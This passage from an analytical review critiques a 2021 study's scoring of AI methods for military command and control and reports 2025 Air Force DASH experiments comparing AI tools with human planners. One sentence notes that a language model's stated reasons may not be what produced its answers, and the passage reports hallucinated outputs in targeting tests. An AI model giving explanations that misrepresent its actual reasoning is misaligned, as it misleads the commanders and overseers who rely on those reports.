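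The preferred method depends on whether the planners have ten minutes. Under Air Force doctrine they have 24 hours, which favors the optimizer. Walsh and colleagues answered that new information can arrive during the day and force a quick change of plan, and that real problems may include many more targets. Both points are fair, but readers can't see them in a single rating for efficiency.

That rating is also shaky. On the study's own scale, a 0 means that computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, a 1 means polynomial growth, a 2 means linear growth and a 4 means no growth at all. The study gives the optimizer 0 but describes its growth as polynomial, and gives the heuristic 4 but describes its growth as linear or less. Ratings of 1 and 2 would fit those descriptions better, and would cut the heuristic's lead from 23 points to 5. (Optimizers of this type can take exponential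 time in the worst case, so the 0 may be right and the description wrong.)

Walsh and colleagues preferred a hybrid in which the heuristic produces a quick plan and the optimizer improves it for as long as time allows. The hybrid scored 200, one point more than the heuristic alone. It received full marks for both speed and optimality, although after two seconds it has only the heuristic's plan. The idea is sensible, but the reported tests cover only the heuristic and the optimizer separately.

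### Two more hybrids

In another case study, a learning agent flew a simulated aircraft in a modified version of StarCraft II. It had to stay close enough to two moving ground units to classify each as friend or foe. With a perfect sensor, the agent learned this in about 50 hours of game time. When the sensor became less accurate with distance, the agent couldn't keep track of both units after 200 hours. The team then added an algorithm that recommended where to fly, and the agent learned to watch both, though more slowly than with a perfect sensor.

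The recommending algorithm had built-in information about how the sensor's accuracy fell with distance. The experiment shows that correct expert knowledge can make a learning system work despite noise. It did not test what happens when that knowledge is wrong, as it might be if an enemy found a new way to jam the sensor.

The last case study was about an aircrew lost in unfriendly territory. Such events are too rare to train a learning system, so an expert estimated how strongly each action by either side would affect the outcome. An algorithm combined these estimates and used game theory to choose a strategy. Human planners scored 138 alone and 192 with the algorithm.

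Walsh and colleagues attributed the difference to better computational efficiency, soundness, optimality and robustness. But their table gives both options the same rating for robustness, and 30 of the 54 extra points come from assuredness, which they did not discuss. They also did not test whether the algorithm's plans were better than human planners' plans. In their example, they weighted the crew four times as heavily as the secret equipment on the aircraft. Even so, the strategy the algorithm favored about two-thirds of the time used the second of its two rounds to secure or destroy the equipment.

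### Problems with adding up

Walsh and colleagues acknowledged that the ratings are expert judgments, that all critical pairs have equal weight, and that a task's characteristics can change with the situation. The method ignores pairs below the cutoff, even those that narrowly miss it.

Adding the products is also a problem because strength in other areas can make up for a complete lack of something essential. An air planner with a 4 for every capability except soundness, where it had a 0, would score 264 out of a possible 284. That is far ahead of the heuristic, even though the planner's plans might be impossible to fly.

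The total also rises with the difficulty of the task. AlphaZero's score nearly doubled when the stakes in chess went up, even though it had no assuredness, so scores can be compared only within the same task. Dividing each score by the maximum possible for its task would correct this. AlphaZero would then score 31 percent with nothing at stake and 32 percent with the highest stakes.

Rejecting any system with a 0 in a critical capability would repair the scoring, but it would also rule out all ten systems in the study for any task that needs both learning and assuredness. The four systems that learn have a 0 for assuredness, and the other six have a 0 for learning. This is probably the best argument for the team's advice to combine methods. It also means that someone has to decide which weaknesses are tolerable in a given operation, because that can't be calculated from the scores.

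### AI in command and control since 2021

None of the ten systems was a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Such a model learns from data but can take on a new task from a few written examples, so it does not clearly belong on either side of the trade-off. It can also give reasons for its answers, although these may not be what actually produced them. The method could still rate such a model, but the 2021 averages are little help in predicting its ratings.

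The Air Force has since tested newer tools in experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported that in August 2025 machines made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. According to the Department of War, two companies' tools each gave more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were about as accurate as people after two weeks of development.

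In the next experiment, in September 2025, people and AI tools had to produce full courses of action that accounted for fuel, risk and timing. Nellis Air Force Base reported that people took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tools took less than a minute and reached 97 percent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) added that Air Force training does not typically cover this kind of scenario, and that the 97 percent figure was for the best of several tools. The human score may therefore understate how well people do on familiar problems. Even so, the AI tools had a large advantage on a task much closer to real C2 than chess is.

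These results weaken any suggestion that AI must struggle with C2 because C2 is so unlike a game. The study's advice on testing holds up better. The study sorted 241 measures of success from 30 DARPA programs. Of the performance measures, 62 percent concerned soundness or optimality and only 10 percent concerned robustness, the capability the panel thought most important. The main DASH figures likewise cover speed and valid answers, but not how the tools perform when conditions change or an enemy interferes.

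According to one of the August results, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. With 6,000 solutions for 20 problems, a commander has about 300 options for each, and if 70 percent are valid, about 90 of the 300 are not. Nobody could check them all in an hour. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also pointed to false outputs and quoted a speaker who wanted a human to make the final decision.

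The case for combining people and machines has strengthened. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported quicker decisions and better human-machine teamwork in another battle management experiment. Assuredness remains the harder problem. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported that Air Force leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents.
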